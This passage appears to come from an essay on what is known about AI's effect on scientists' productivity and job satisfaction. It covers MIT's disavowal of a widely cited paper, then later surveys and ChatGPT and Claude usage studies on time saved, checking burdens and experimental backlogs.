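The paper spread quickly before it had passed peer review. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited it. Nature and The Atlantic also covered it, according to Futurism, and it "floored" professors in the field, according to Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI*.

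Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, took their doubts about it to the university. MIT began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May it announced, in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research.

MIT asked the website hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn and contacted the journal that was considering it. MIT also said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. Privacy rules prevented it from disclosing the outcome of its review, so it did not say exactly what was wrong with the data. Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

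None of the paper's figures count as evidence, including those on job satisfaction. Several common claims about AI in science relied on them:

- AI greatly increases the number of materials that scientists discover.
- The best scientists gain most, because they can tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones.
- AI takes over the creative work and leaves scientists to evaluate its ideas.
- Most scientists enjoy their work less as a result.

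Any of these could still be true, but they need support from other research. That includes the last one, even though it fits self-determination theory and resembles what some radiotherapy planners feared, because untrustworthy data can't confirm a theory.

Corrections also spread more slowly than the original claims. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) discussed the paper in April and later added a note about MIT's statement. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cited the study in their 2025 working paper as part of the evidence that technology can make work less satisfying, then dropped it from the 2026 article. Older articles and reports may still repeat the numbers without a warning, so a figure such as 44% or 82% is worth tracing to its source.

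### What scientists report instead

More reliable data on scientists are now available, though they cover time much more than satisfaction. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), mainly from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and they reported saving nearly seven hours a week.

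Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that this average covers only scientists who said AI saved them time overall, so the average for all scientists must be lower. The scientists also estimated the savings themselves, and METR's first trial showed that experienced developers can badly misjudge such savings. The survey may also overrepresent frequent AI users, because the researchers recruited participants through online panels.

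Scientists said they put most of the saved time back into research, while office workers who spent less time on email did not take on different tasks. The scientists' result sounds better, but the extra research is not necessarily the kind they enjoy.

AI has sped up some stages of science more than others. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and AI helps its scientists increase their output from 12 ideas a month to 20, the backlog grows by ten ideas a month instead of two.

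Some scientists might find a long list of promising ideas exciting, while others might be frustrated that they can't test them. Their reaction also depends on what work they like doing. A biologist who prefers experiments to writing may be glad to spend more of the week at the bench, but a theorist who has to wait months for somebody else's results may not welcome the change.

Checking has grown too. Among scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A quarter of the seven-hour average saving is an hour and three-quarters, though it isn't clear whether that average already allows for checking. In some fields, checking a prediction means running an experiment, which may be far more interesting than reading a chatbot's summary for mistakes.

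In an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said most scientists reported that AI had given them more access to ideas from other fields and broadened research agendas, rather like the product developers who went beyond their specialty. But about half also said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. If scientists mostly pursue questions that AI makes easy, their work could become less varied and challenging even while they get more done.

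Codreanu thinks AI could help laboratories score hypotheses and decide which to test. This might reduce the backlog, but it would also involve AI in one of the most interesting decisions scientists still make. The Procter & Gamble results are another reason for caution, because people who had used AI were worse at picking their best idea. A laboratory could use AI to estimate the cost and difficulty of each experiment and let its scientists decide which questions matter.

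Scientists' ChatGPT messages suggest that they still do much of this thinking. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists looking for a new direction often asked the AI to propose one. When developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it, which is closer to collaborative use.

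The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. The other two-thirds are hard to interpret, because a scientist who sent no further message may have checked the answer elsewhere, found nothing wrong or accepted it without thinking. All three researchers had ties to OpenAI, and the scientists, who had enrolled in a special ChatGPT plan, may be more enthusiastic than their colleagues.

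Codreanu and colleagues report four main findings, none of which concerns job satisfaction. Usage records can't fill that gap, even large ones such as the 207,000 research sessions with Claude behind Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026). These records show what people ask an AI to do, but not whether they would rather have done it themselves.

A trial could answer that by giving an AI tool to some randomly chosen laboratories before others, much as the electronics manufacturer did with its developers. Researchers could count confirmed discoveries and ask scientists, before and after the tool was introduced, how they felt about choosing questions, running experiments and checking results. Asking about each task separately would help because a scientist might enjoy one more and another less, and an overall satisfaction score would hide both changes.
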